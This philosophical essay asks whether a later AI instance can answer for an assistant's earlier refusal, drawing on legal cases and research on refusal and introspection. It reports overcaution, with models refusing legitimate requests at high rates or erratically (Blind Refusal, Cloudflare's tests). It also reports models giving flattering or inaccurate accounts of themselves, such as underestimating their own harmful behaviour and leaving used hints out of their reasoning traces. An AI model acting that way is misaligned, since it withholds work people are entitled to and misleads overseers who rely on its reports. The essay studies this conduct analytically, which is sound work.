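Assistants often carry nothing from one conversation to the next, so they can be compared with people who have amnesia. Perhaps the nearest match is a man in a 2003 English case, summarized in LCCSA's *R v M (2003)*. His lawyers argued that he had anterograde amnesia, a serious impairment of short-term memory, and could not follow his trial. The jury found him fit to be tried, and the appeal court let its decision stand. Within a single conversation, an assistant usually has less trouble than his lawyers described, because it can still work from the earlier text.

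However, the comparison with amnesia depends on the one who acted still being present. Nobody doubted that Wilson was the same man before and after the crash. In the researcher's case, the instance that refused has ended, and a fresh instance never had the memory. Showing it the transcript is more like showing the police file to a stranger and asking why they robbed the pharmacy than like showing the file to Wilson. The comparison with Wilson works only if the model version is what refused.

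The unfit defendant is also still there, and may recover. According to a later decision in Antoine's case on BAILII, a database of court judgments, prosecutors intended to revive the charges if he ever became well enough. Reopening the saved conversation differs from such a recovery because nothing has damaged the model's ability to reason the way illness damaged Antoine's ability to reason about the charge.

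If the refuser was the instance itself, it most resembles a defendant who has died. In December 2015 an English court found Lord Janner, an 87-year-old politician with dementia, unfit to stand trial on 22 charges of sexual offences, and it planned a hearing on the facts under section 4A for the following April. He died within days. Jewish News' *Child sex abuse case dropped against Lord Janner after death* quotes the prosecutor's reason for ending the case: "There is no longer someone to convict or acquit." The court already could not reach a verdict because he was unfit, and after he died it could not make a finding on the facts either. A public inquiry could still investigate the allegations, but the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (2016) said when it resumed its investigation that it had no power to find anyone criminally liable.

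In 2013, a Moscow court convicted Sergei Magnitsky of tax evasion, although he had already died in custody. OCCRP's *A Decade After His Death, Magnitsky Beats Russia in European Court* reports that the European Court of Human Rights later condemned the trial because criminal liability ends when the person who committed the act dies.

Melissaris, in *Trying the Dead*, argues that posthumous trials could be legitimate. A wrong does not disappear when the wrongdoer dies, and its victims still have a claim to see the community acknowledge it. He thinks the main obstacle is that the dead cannot receive an explanation of why the community holds them responsible, which it owes to any person capable of reasoning. He considers problems of evidence less important. He believes that full legal representation and clear rules laid down in advance could overcome the main obstacle, though he accepts that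 English law is not yet ready. Under his proposal, an advocate would speak for the dead, who still could not answer for themselves.

The comparison with death is also imperfect, because nobody can restore a dead man's last conversation and let him continue it. Whether reopening an AI's conversation brings back the instance that refused, or only its words, depends on what made it that particular instance.

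A fresh instance has no good counterpart among these defendants. An unfit defendant is certainly the person accused but cannot reason about the charge, whereas a fresh instance can discuss the refusal at length but may not be the one who refused. The closest figure in an English court is the person appointed to put an unfit defendant's case, who may argue it well but is not answering for their own actions.

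### Three tests for anyone who offers to answer

Someone who offers to answer for the refusal should know the refuser's reasons, have a tie to the refusal that makes it theirs to defend, and be able to respond to a challenge. These three tests draw on points that the judges, Smith and Duff make separately, though none of them proposes the tests as a set. Imagining a person who meets only two of the tests helps show why the third is necessary.

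After the crash, Wilson had an obvious tie to the robbery and could discuss it rationally, but he did not know his reasons. He might have guessed that his companion had forced him, but his lawyer could have made the same guess. Guessing is even easier with the refusal, because many good reasons fit its two short sentences. If a later instance offers a reason that the original never considered, it may make a sound case for refusing such requests, but it has not told the researcher why the original refused this one.

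Someone can know the reasons for a refusal without remembering them. The judges in Wilson's case accepted that a defendant could learn about the events from other sources, and a record of the instance's reasoning, if one survives, could serve the same purpose. But records usually show what somebody did more clearly than why. Eyewitnesses could place Wilson in the pharmacy without knowing what he was thinking. Someone who wants to answer for the refusal therefore needs evidence of the reasons as well as proof that it took place.

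A person with no tie to an act can be a witness or an advocate but cannot answer for it. If an unfit defendant had told his lawyer everything before he fell ill, she would know his reasons and could meet any objection. She could explain the act and argue that it was justified. But because she did not commit it, she could not apologize for it as her own or take it back, and if someone blamed her for it, she could correctly reply that her client did it.

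A person or company can be tied to an act they did not perform, and so have something to answer for, because the matter was in their charge beforehand. Duff mentions that English law holds parents responsible when their children miss school, because it was the parents' job to make sure they attended. Someone in that position answers for their own part in the matter, so a parent who explains how the child came to miss school has not yet given the child's reasons for staying away.

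The last test excludes a dead man who left a letter explaining what he did. The letter gives his reasons for his own act, but if a reader finds a flaw in them, the man can neither defend the point nor concede it. The two sentences in the researcher's transcript have the same limitation. They give at least part of the instance's reasons in its own words, but they contain no reply to the objection about taxi receipts. Fluency is not enough to pass this test. Someone who agrees with every criticism, or repeats the same defence against all of them, has not responded, because the criticism made no difference to what they said.

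If models are not moral agents, there was no refuser whose reasons anyone could know, so the tests apply instead to the company's decision to build or sell an assistant that refuses such requests. Whoever answers for that decision must know why the company made it, have had some responsibility for it, and be able to reply when the researcher objects. A fresh instance of the model could still suggest arguments, as a search engine might, but the company would have to decide whether to endorse them.

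## Check that the refusal expressed a judgement

All three tests assume that the assistant had reasons for refusing. If a filter or a quirk of training stopped it, it had none, and any reasons a later instance offers are invented. The researcher could still look for a cause, but nobody would have a justifying reason to defend. It therefore makes sense to check whether the assistant had reasons before asking anyone to answer for the refusal.

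For this purpose, a refusal expresses a judgement if it depended on the reasons for and against granting the request. Sceptics such as Keshet can use the same check to find out which human decision to question. A company may have decided to install a filter, write a hidden instruction, or train a model that weighs values for itself.

### Four sources of a refusal

A filter is a separate program that inspects text entering or leaving the model and blocks some of it. Users typically see a stock message, and no argument changes it. The same model often answers normally through a route that bypasses the filter, such as the API that programmers use to build on it. The refusal the researcher received mentioned future models and silence about wrongdoing, which a simple filter could not have written.

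A deployer's instruction sits in the hidden text at the start of the conversation. If it caused the refusal, the refusal should disappear when the same request goes to the same model without that text. The software company could make this comparison in minutes. However, a vague instruction is less likely to cause a refusal than one might expect. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested hidden instructions that GPT-5 had written to push a model towards refusing or complying. One of them placed the conversation in a children's after-school homework programme. These instructions hardly ever turned a helpful reply into a refusal, which the paper attributes to safety training. But they only described a setting, and a direct ban on a topic would presumably cause more refusals.

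A trained reflex ties refusal to some surface feature of the request, whatever the request is for. It can be detected by changing something irrelevant to the request's merits and seeing whether the reply changes. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an informal test, found that the phrase raised refusals of a harmless paraphrasing task in two of four models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses overall, and found that a blank image can shift the threshold for refusing. A blank image contains no information about the request, so it gives the model no reason to become more or less willing to help.

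The remaining possibility is that the model weighed considerations. If so, its reply should change when those considerations change, but not when only the wording of the request does. Such a refusal will often mention details of the request or propose a version that avoids the objection.

Moral language is much weaker evidence of a judgement. In the experiments in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and added it while a model was handling harmless requests. When asked to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, the model declined, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". It gave a moral reason for a refusal that the researchers had caused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes how simple the mechanism is, but the example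 doesn't depend on that.

How much a refusal explains also varies with the subject. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) compares blunt refusals with those that appeal to a principle, across five models. In finance, 5.2% of refusals were blunt, but on a set of principles held out from training the share was 58.5%. The paper's own method for teaching models to follow principles cut that share to 34.2%. A refusal may therefore cite a principle because of the topic and the training, so the researcher cannot infer much from the words "on principle".

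### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when someone asked who he was, the reply began, then vanished, and was replaced by the error message "I'm unable to produce a response." The conversation then ended, and users had to open a new one, according to Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024). People tried ciphers and riddles without success. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes one failed attempt, which asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Several other names had the same effect, including those of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

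Some users suspected that a member of the Rothschild banking family who shares the name had asked for its removal, but the reporters found no evidence of this. They found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the model. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output before it reached the user. Such filters may date from 2023, when an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery. The model had started to answer and another program deleted the answer, so the model had not refused.

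Users asked ChatGPT about the problem, and different instances gave different accounts. Cuthbertson reported that one claimed to have no restrictions on specific names, apart from some privacy and copyright criteria. Another was given the name disguised as "d@vid m@yer". According to NDTV, it replied much more confidently that the name "closely matches a sensitive or flagged entity" and that such safeguards prevent misuse and protect privacy. After OpenAI had lifted the block, a third instance said, "I'm not sure what happened there!", according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a syndicated New York Times article. The second instance came closest to OpenAI's later explanation, but it was presumably guessing from what such blocks are usually for, since nothing suggests that it could inspect the filter.

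OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", but did not explain why the tool had flagged it and declined to discuss the circumstances. OpenAI therefore gave an incomplete causal explanation of the block, but it also disavowed the block, and on Hubbs's view of answerability a disavowal can be enough.

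The other names still stopped ChatGPT after OpenAI had fixed the first one, so "a tool made a mistake" did not explain those blocks. A filter has no reasons of its own, but if somebody at OpenAI chose to block Turley's name, Turley could reasonably ask to hear that person's reasons. Turley told reporters that OpenAI had never been in touch.

### What experiments show about refusal and judgement

Most refusals are harder to diagnose than an error message, and experiments give some idea of how often judgement lies behind them.

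Some evidence suggests that a model's attitudes can shape its conduct well beyond the examples it learned from. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told that they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor, and were trained on reactions that someone with a certain belief might have. The models then tended to choose that belief in a questionnaire. They still did so at above-chance rates when the counselling scene was removed or replaced with a standard assistant's instructions, although the effect shrank to between 44 and 88% of its original size. The models' behaviour on unrelated tasks changed too. For example, they became 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. Stating the belief in the prompt reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14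 of 16 combinations of task and model, which suggests that they came from the belief and not from the training method.

Giving up after criticism differs from refusing on principle. But if attitudes spread in this way, a model that has learned to regard silence about wrongdoing as bad might well refuse to help keep wrongdoing quiet, even if nobody trained it to refuse such requests. That refusal would be closer to a judgement than to a reflex.

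There is also evidence from models that developers have trained to comply with everything, which researchers use to test dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that one such version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. That version, and a similar one of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often expressed regret when users questioned them about harmful requests they had carried out. If refusing were merely a reflex, one might expect nothing to remain once training had removed it. A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion, that refusal must be superficial if training can remove it and leave the regret. Both could be partly right. A model may evaluate a request in one way and decide whether to refuse it in another, in which case neither is a safe guide to the other. (The regret might also be a habit of agreeing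 with whoever asks a reproachful question.)

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a separation of this kind in OLMo-3, an openly published model. Using 42 matched pairs of requests, the experimenters transferred part of the model's internal activity from one request to its twin and measured how far this moved its moral verdict and its tendency to refuse. As they increased the transferred activity that carries moral information from one dimension to sixteen, the effect on the verdict rose from 0.05 to 0.66. The effect on refusal reached 0.27 at three dimensions and then levelled off. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the model's other information about right and wrong. The paper's subtitle mentions exceptions in other model families, so this may not hold for the researcher's assistant.

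*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the largest study of the question, tested 18 configurations of models that were current that spring on 1,290 situations, written with a model's help, in which a user wants to get round a rule. The rule was just and properly applied in a control group, and indefensible in the rest, at least for this user: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was absurd or unjust, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The models failed to give usable help with 75.4% of the indefensible rules. More than half of these refusals discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. The models still refused 59.6% of the requests that called for no hazardous knowledge, so dangerous content does not explain the refusals.

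Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are disconnected from their ability to reason about rules. That may be too strong. They count a reply as a refusal whenever the user cannot act on it, so a model that agrees that a landlord's rule is unjust and recommends a formal complaint counts as refusing. Many thoughtful people would give the same advice. The merits of the rule also made some difference, since the models helped in 24.6% of the cases with indefensible rules and only 4.2% of the controls. But the model that graded the replies labeled some as containing moral discussion when human readers found none, so the models probably did less weighing than the figures suggest.

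The models also differed greatly. Grok 4 helped to evade 58% of the indefensible rules but also a third of the sound ones, which looks more like permissiveness than discernment. GPT-5.4 helped with about one indefensible rule in ten, whether or not it could reason at length first. *Blind Refusal*, the study authors' article in the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, adds that Claude and Gemini often considered who was asking and what would follow. The researcher can therefore learn little about the one assistant that refused from an average over 18 configurations.

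The best-known report of erratic refusals is *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its own code. The version it used lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to generally available models, so the refusals presumably came from the model itself. The model refused to look for security flaws in one project, then agreed to do the same work on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious bugs but would not write a program to demonstrate them until someone reworded the request. Even identical requests could produce different outcomes.

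This is good evidence that the model had no settled judgement about the task, but Cloudflare gives no counts, and "unrelated" is Cloudflare's own description. A model must rely mostly on context to decide whether it is talking to a defender or an attacker, so a detail that seems irrelevant to an engineer could reasonably affect its decision. The variation between identical requests is harder to justify this way, because nothing in the request had changed.

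### Running the request again

The researcher can send the same request to many fresh instances and count the refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different runs. Part of this variation arose because refusals are hard to tell from hedged answers. When Larsen merged the two categories, the average fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. In the model he examined most closely, verdicts on copyright requests varied a lot, while those on self-harm requests hardly varied, probably because training gives clearer guidance on self-harm. The researcher's request is more like the copyright ones, since reasonable people could disagree about it. Larger models may be more consistent, though Cloudflare's experience suggests that their verdicts can vary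 too.

The runs need the same model version, hidden instructions and settings as the original conversation, so the researcher will probably have to ask the software company to do them. If the company has changed the version, instructions or settings in the past three weeks, the results will be for a different assistant. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each piece of text is chosen, is particularly important. The verdict changed between runs for 5 to 12% of Larsen's requests at the lowest temperature and 13 to 24% at the highest. Each run also needs a new conversation, because an instance that can see an earlier refusal may repeat it.

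Someone must decide what counts as a refusal before reading the replies. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply if the assistant says it will not help, even if it then helps, but does not count a warning or a silent change of subject. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out replies that only mention a missing tool. To identify refusals on principle, it would be sensible to count only replies that both decline the work and object to it, and to list partial help, clarifying questions and error messages separately.

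Suppose that 18 of 20 fresh instances refuse. The observed share is 90%, but the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The textbook margin of error would put it between 77% and an impossible 103%. The Wilson method, which Larsen also uses, avoids this problem. For an observed share p in n runs, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70 to 97%. If only 11 of the 20 refuse, the interval is about 34 to 74%.

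Eighteen refusals support the claim that this version is disposed to refuse this request, because even the low end of the interval is a clear majority. The laboratory should expect the same reply next time and change either the request or the assistant. With only eleven refusals, the underlying rate might be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters, so the researcher could not even claim that the assistant usually refuses. A second attempt on the same afternoon might well have produced the examples.

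Fewer runs are rarely enough. Larsen found that three were usually enough to identify a model's most common verdict, but estimating a rate is harder. Three refusals in three runs would give an interval of 44% to 100% for the refusal rate.

A high and stable refusal rate still does not reveal the reasons for refusing. The filter on David Mayer's name was almost perfectly consistent, yet it involved no judgement by the model. The rate also does not distinguish between good reasons. Eighteen instances might refuse on the grounds that the small model will ignore embezzlement, or that a quieter model would be harder to oversee. Asking them may not establish which reason applied, since in *Self-CTRL* (2026) a model's explanations predicted its refusals with an accuracy of only 0.36 before special training.

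To learn more, the researcher can change the request and run it again. One new version should alter only the wording, and another should alter something that matters morally. These results are invented:

| Request | Refusals in 20 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As first sent | 18 | 70–97% |
| Reworded, without "suspicious" or "wrongdoing" | 17 | 64–95% |
| The small model raises its suspicion with the person who made the claim | 4 | 8–42% |

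Rewording the request makes no detectable difference here, but removing the silence does, as we would expect if the assistant were weighing the harm of silence. If the reworded request had produced only four refusals, a reflex triggered by the wording would be the better explanation. If the original request produced only four refusals when the company left out its hidden instructions, the researcher should ask the company about those instructions.

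One pair of variants is not conclusive, because any change of substance also changes the words. Several versions of each kind would be better. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used two paraphrases of every request. It also helps to check that a supposedly irrelevant change was irrelevant. *Which Words a Model Fears* added a stray word to a prompt, then checked whether the reply had treated the word as part of the request.

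Even a clear pattern describes only the version's tendencies, not what happened in the episode three weeks ago. The pattern makes it likely that the original instance was responding to the prospect of silence, just as knowing someone's habits makes a motive likely. But it cannot show that this instance considered the taxi receipts and thought them less important.

### A refusal that happens only once

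Suppose instead that only one of the 20 fresh instances refuses, which gives an interval of about 1 to 24%. The head of the laboratory might dismiss the original refusal as noise, but one could object that people make judgements they would not repeat. A juror in a close case may vote to acquit after long thought, knowing they could easily have voted the other way, and nobody would call the vote a reflex. Smith's theory supports the objection, because an act can reflect someone's evaluation of reasons even if they would not evaluate them the same way every time.

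The objection is correct, and it applies to models that reason in writing before they reply. Two instances given the same text can notice different things about the request because their first few sentences differ by chance. One might think of embezzlement and refuse, while the other thinks only of taxi receipts and complies. Each reply could still follow from its own reasoning, even though chance affected what that reasoning considered. Keshet would regard the whole process as a roll of the dice, but chance also affects what people think of, so the randomness alone does not prove his point.

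A low rate therefore counts against attributability more than against answerability. It suggests the refusal was not typical of the model version, so calling the assistant preachy would be unfair. This one instance may still have had a reason.

People can ask the juror about the vote afterwards and compare it with other things the juror has said and done. They can't do this with the instance, which did nothing outside this one conversation. Running the model again will not help, because it will nearly always comply. The remaining evidence is the original conversation, including any hidden reasoning that the developer or deployer has kept. If that record shows the instance weighing the request and deciding against it, the refusal probably expressed a judgement, even if such refusals are rare. If nobody kept the reasoning, the researcher has only the two sentences, which state an objection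 but don't show whether it caused the refusal.

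## Ask a later instance

The researcher's easiest option is to ask the assistant. They could reopen the saved conversation and type "Why?" under the refusal, paste the transcript into a new conversation, or start a new conversation with only "Three weeks ago you refused to write my training examples. Why?" Each method will probably produce a polite, plausible paragraph within seconds. The three paragraphs may look much alike, but the evidence behind them differs greatly.

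### Reopening the saved conversation

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. The internal values it computed for each token of the refusal are gone. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how a system can restore these values by running the stored text through the model again. If the model version is the same, the new values match the old ones except for tiny rounding differences. A different version computes different values from the same text.

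In their example, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ..." and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it had begun the second line. If someone interrupted the model after "His hunger" and resumed with the same version, that representation would come back and steer the line towards "rabbit" again. Another model might end the line with "habit" instead.

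Reopening the conversation could therefore restore part of what produced the refusal, including things that never appeared in the text. This requires the same model version, the same hidden instructions and any hidden reasoning. If the system stored the refusal but not the reasoning that led to it, the model will compute its internal values from a conversation that lacks that reasoning.

Whether a later instance is the one that refused depends on what the researcher was originally talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it was a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a single conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rules out the model itself because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. He rules out the hardware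 because successive replies may come from servers thousands of miles apart, each also handling other people's conversations. The thread persists through a series of processing steps, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity, meaning roughly that it behaves as if it had beliefs and desires.

On Chalmers's view, the one that refused has returned. The three weeks matter no more than the seconds the researcher spent typing. This is true even if the software company has since switched to another model version, because a thread can pass from one model to another.

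Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, thinks no one was there during the conversation who could return later. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, connected only by a written record. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. The doctors are still separate people, even if good notes help each one take over from the last.

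If Birch is right, closing the conversation made no difference. If the researcher had asked "Why?" ten seconds after the refusal, the reply would still have come from a new event with only the record to go on. On this view, nobody could question the author of any assistant's refusal, even while the conversation was open.

The usual reply to Birch draws on Derek Parfit, who analysed a person's survival in terms of psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Overlapping chains of such connections link an old woman to the child she was, even if she has forgotten her childhood. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that these chains are what matters, whatever produces them. He thought nothing important would be lost if a machine destroyed someone's body and built an exact replica on Mars.

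Keeling and Street apply this to the doctors. If the second doctor were a duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous, and two running copies of one model are such duplicates. Beckmann and Butlin add that the written record is only one of many connections within a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 streams of information from the first hundred tokens. Some of these streams carry something like an intention, as in the rabbit example.

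This is a good answer to Birch while a conversation is running. Once the conversation has closed, the streams are gone, and the same version can only rebuild them from the text. Beckmann and Butlin discuss this kind of rebuilding for conversations that move between servers. They leave open whether there is one instance whose states the system periodically reconstructs, or a new instance that begins by repeating its predecessor's history. Reopening a conversation after three weeks is the same operation after a longer wait. A follower of Parfit need not choose between the two readings, because the psychological connections are the same on both.

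The choice of model version matters more. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers here, concluding that a new version brings a second mind into the conversation because it replaces all the internal states at once. Keeling and Street could still allow continuity. They think the character a user talks to arises between the user and the model, and that the conversation preserves it even when several models contribute. But if the researcher's side of the exchange helps to sustain the character, the head of the laboratory may not get quite the same one by taking over the keyboard.

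Reopening also differs from a person's return because it can happen many times over. Suppose the researcher opens two copies of the saved conversation and complains about the taxi receipts in both. One copy defends the refusal and the other withdraws it. Each has the same claim to be the refuser, so the researcher cannot report that the refuser has changed its mind. Parfit discussed people who divide in two and concluded that it does not matter which of the resulting people, if either, is the original. That may comfort someone worried about survival, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs one answer and can only report how the copies' answers split.

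Of all later instances, a reopened conversation therefore has the strongest claim to the tie that answering for the refusal requires. It has that tie on Chalmers's view, and on Beckmann and Butlin's if the model version is unchanged and the rebuilt instance counts as the old one, but not on Birch's. If models are not moral agents, reopening the conversation cannot bring back a refuser, but it reproduces the conditions of the refusal as closely as possible, which helps in finding the cause.

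### Whether it knows why it refused

Even if a later instance counts as the same AI that refused, it can answer for the refusal only if it knows why it refused. A fluent explanation is poor evidence that it does, because models learn from so much human writing in which people explain themselves.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, designed to separate self-knowledge from imitation. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as "dust", and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. The model then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model tested, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed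 to notice one.

Another experiment comes closer to the researcher's question. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply, the model often accepted the word as its own. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model was apparently checking its internal activity from before it replied.

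The best reason to prefer a reopened conversation to a transcript is that the same version of the model rebuilds those earlier states and can sometimes consult them. But the experiment also shows that an honest-looking answer can be wrong. When the model accepted "bread", it made up an explanation of why the word had occurred to it. In one published example it found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it, while in another it confidently gave a more plausible one. Explaining one stray word is also very different from giving the reasons for a refusal, and Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails.

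A model may also be able to detect more about its internal states than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. Signs of detection were visible inside the model but faded in the last stages of processing. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If a model in a reopened conversation replies that it has no access to its reasons, the reply may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about AI. But a researcher who encourages it to look harder may also lead it to invent an answer.

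Even if the model gave its reasons correctly, that would not prove it had examined its internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that accurate self-reports may not require any access to those states. In one line of research, models seemed to have an advantage in describing themselves, but most of it disappeared once the experimenters accounted for similar models behaving similarly.

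The model in the reopened conversation must also be able to tell whether it wrote the refusal, since a deployer may have inserted it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial choices, such as whether a model prefers independent video games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently, inserted text into its replies, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55 and 68%, depending on where the inserted text was, while guessing would score 50%. It never disowned its own text, but it missed most of the insertions. Under the most explicit questioning, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

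The results were less reassuring on longer programming tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. A model's answer about whether it wrote something can therefore reflect how good the work looks, or little more than a habit of denial.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers a possible reason why a model can recognise a text without saying so. Each of five models was more certain about what came next when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's. In this sense the models recognised their own writing without being asked. But when asked outright whether someone had inserted part of a reply, they used a different mechanism, which became active only just before they answered. A model can therefore process its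 own words differently without using that difference in its explicit answer.

Written reasoning isn't a complete record either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Any hidden reasoning the developer kept from the refusal may show the instance weighing silence against false alarms but omit what led it to refuse, such as a line in the deployer's instructions.

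People often fail in the same way, so it may seem unfair to demand so much of a model. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and hardly any of them would believe that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an onlooker would use.

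We still treat people as answerable, partly because they have to live with the explanations they give. A manager who says she dismissed someone for lateness must either dismiss the next latecomer or explain the difference. Even if lateness wasn't her real reason, she has committed herself to it, and her colleagues can hold her to it. The instance in a reopened conversation can also commit itself to an explanation, but only until someone closes the conversation again. The researcher cannot wait to see how that instance behaves next month, so it matters more whether the AI knew its reasons when it refused.

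### Showing the transcript to a fresh instance

Pasting the transcript into a new conversation differs from reopening the old one. The model receives the same words, but as part of a user's message instead of as its own earlier turn, so the states it computes are those of a model reading about a refusal. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, the same text affected a model's certainty differently depending on whose turn it appeared in. The new instance also lacks the hidden instructions and any hidden reasoning from the original conversation, unless somebody supplies them.

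A later instance can do three things with what it reads. It can report the recorded reasons: "The assistant objected to making a future model more likely to stay silent about wrongdoing." It can interpret them: "It was probably worried that the small model would also ignore embezzlement." Or it can adopt the refusal: "I won't write these examples either, because several hundred examples of silence could teach the model to ignore serious fraud." A single reply often shifts between these without a change of tone, so the researcher has to separate them.

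A report is the safest of these because the researcher can check it against the transcript. It is also the least informative, since any reader of the transcript could have written it, and it includes only the reasons the refuser wrote down. If the researcher objects to those reasons, the fresh instance can only repeat them when it is only reporting.

A later instance's interpretation would be more useful if models had special insight into others of their kind. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this in twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how each model behaved in nine sets of tests, on matters such as lying under pressure and giving up correct answers when a user objects, and asked it to predict its own results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour, which would be 1 for perfect predictions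 and about 0 for useless ones, was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions. But the same model's predictions about AI agents in general correlated with its behaviour at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves did so at 0.35.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past behaviour. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and being the model it described was no advantage. The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

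These tests concern how often a model does something, so they do not rule out insight into why it refused in a single case, but they remove the main reason to expect such insight. If a fresh instance cites embezzlement as the reason for the refusal, the researcher could get an equally good interpretation from another company's model or a thoughtful colleague.

Adoption is the most appealing of the three because a fresh instance that adopts the refusal can argue about it, using the reasons it has just given, and can respond to the point about taxi receipts. But it may be making a new refusal rather than answering for the one from three weeks ago.

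The law of agency offers some support for the first possibility. If an employee orders desks in a company's name without permission, the company can ratify the order afterwards, and it then owes the money as if it had authorised the purchase from the start. Adopting an act can thus create a responsibility that reaches back in time. But only the company can do this, because the employee acted in its name. A passer-by who likes the desks can offer to pay for them, but cannot ratify the order. The original instance did not refuse in the name of some future conversation, so a fresh instance looks more like the passer-by. (If it refused on behalf of the model version, the case would be different, but then the version would be the one to ratify.)

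A fresh instance can share the judgement behind an earlier refusal and defend it well, but it cannot apologise for that refusal or take it back. One might also argue from Smith's theory that the judgement is what matters, and that a fresh instance which weighs the same reasons in the same way is perhaps defending the very judgement that produced the refusal. But two jurors who acquit for identical reasons each answer only for their own vote. If one later admits to having misunderstood the evidence, that does not retract the other's vote.

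A fresh instance that adopts the earlier refusal is therefore making a new one, which it can answer for while its conversation lasts. This may be all the laboratory needs. If the researcher explains the problem and the fresh instance agrees to write examples in which the small model raises its suspicion with the person who made the claim, work can resume that afternoon. But a different instance will have judged a different request, perhaps with a better explanation of the project, so the head of the laboratory would be wrong to conclude that "the assistant has admitted it was a mistake".

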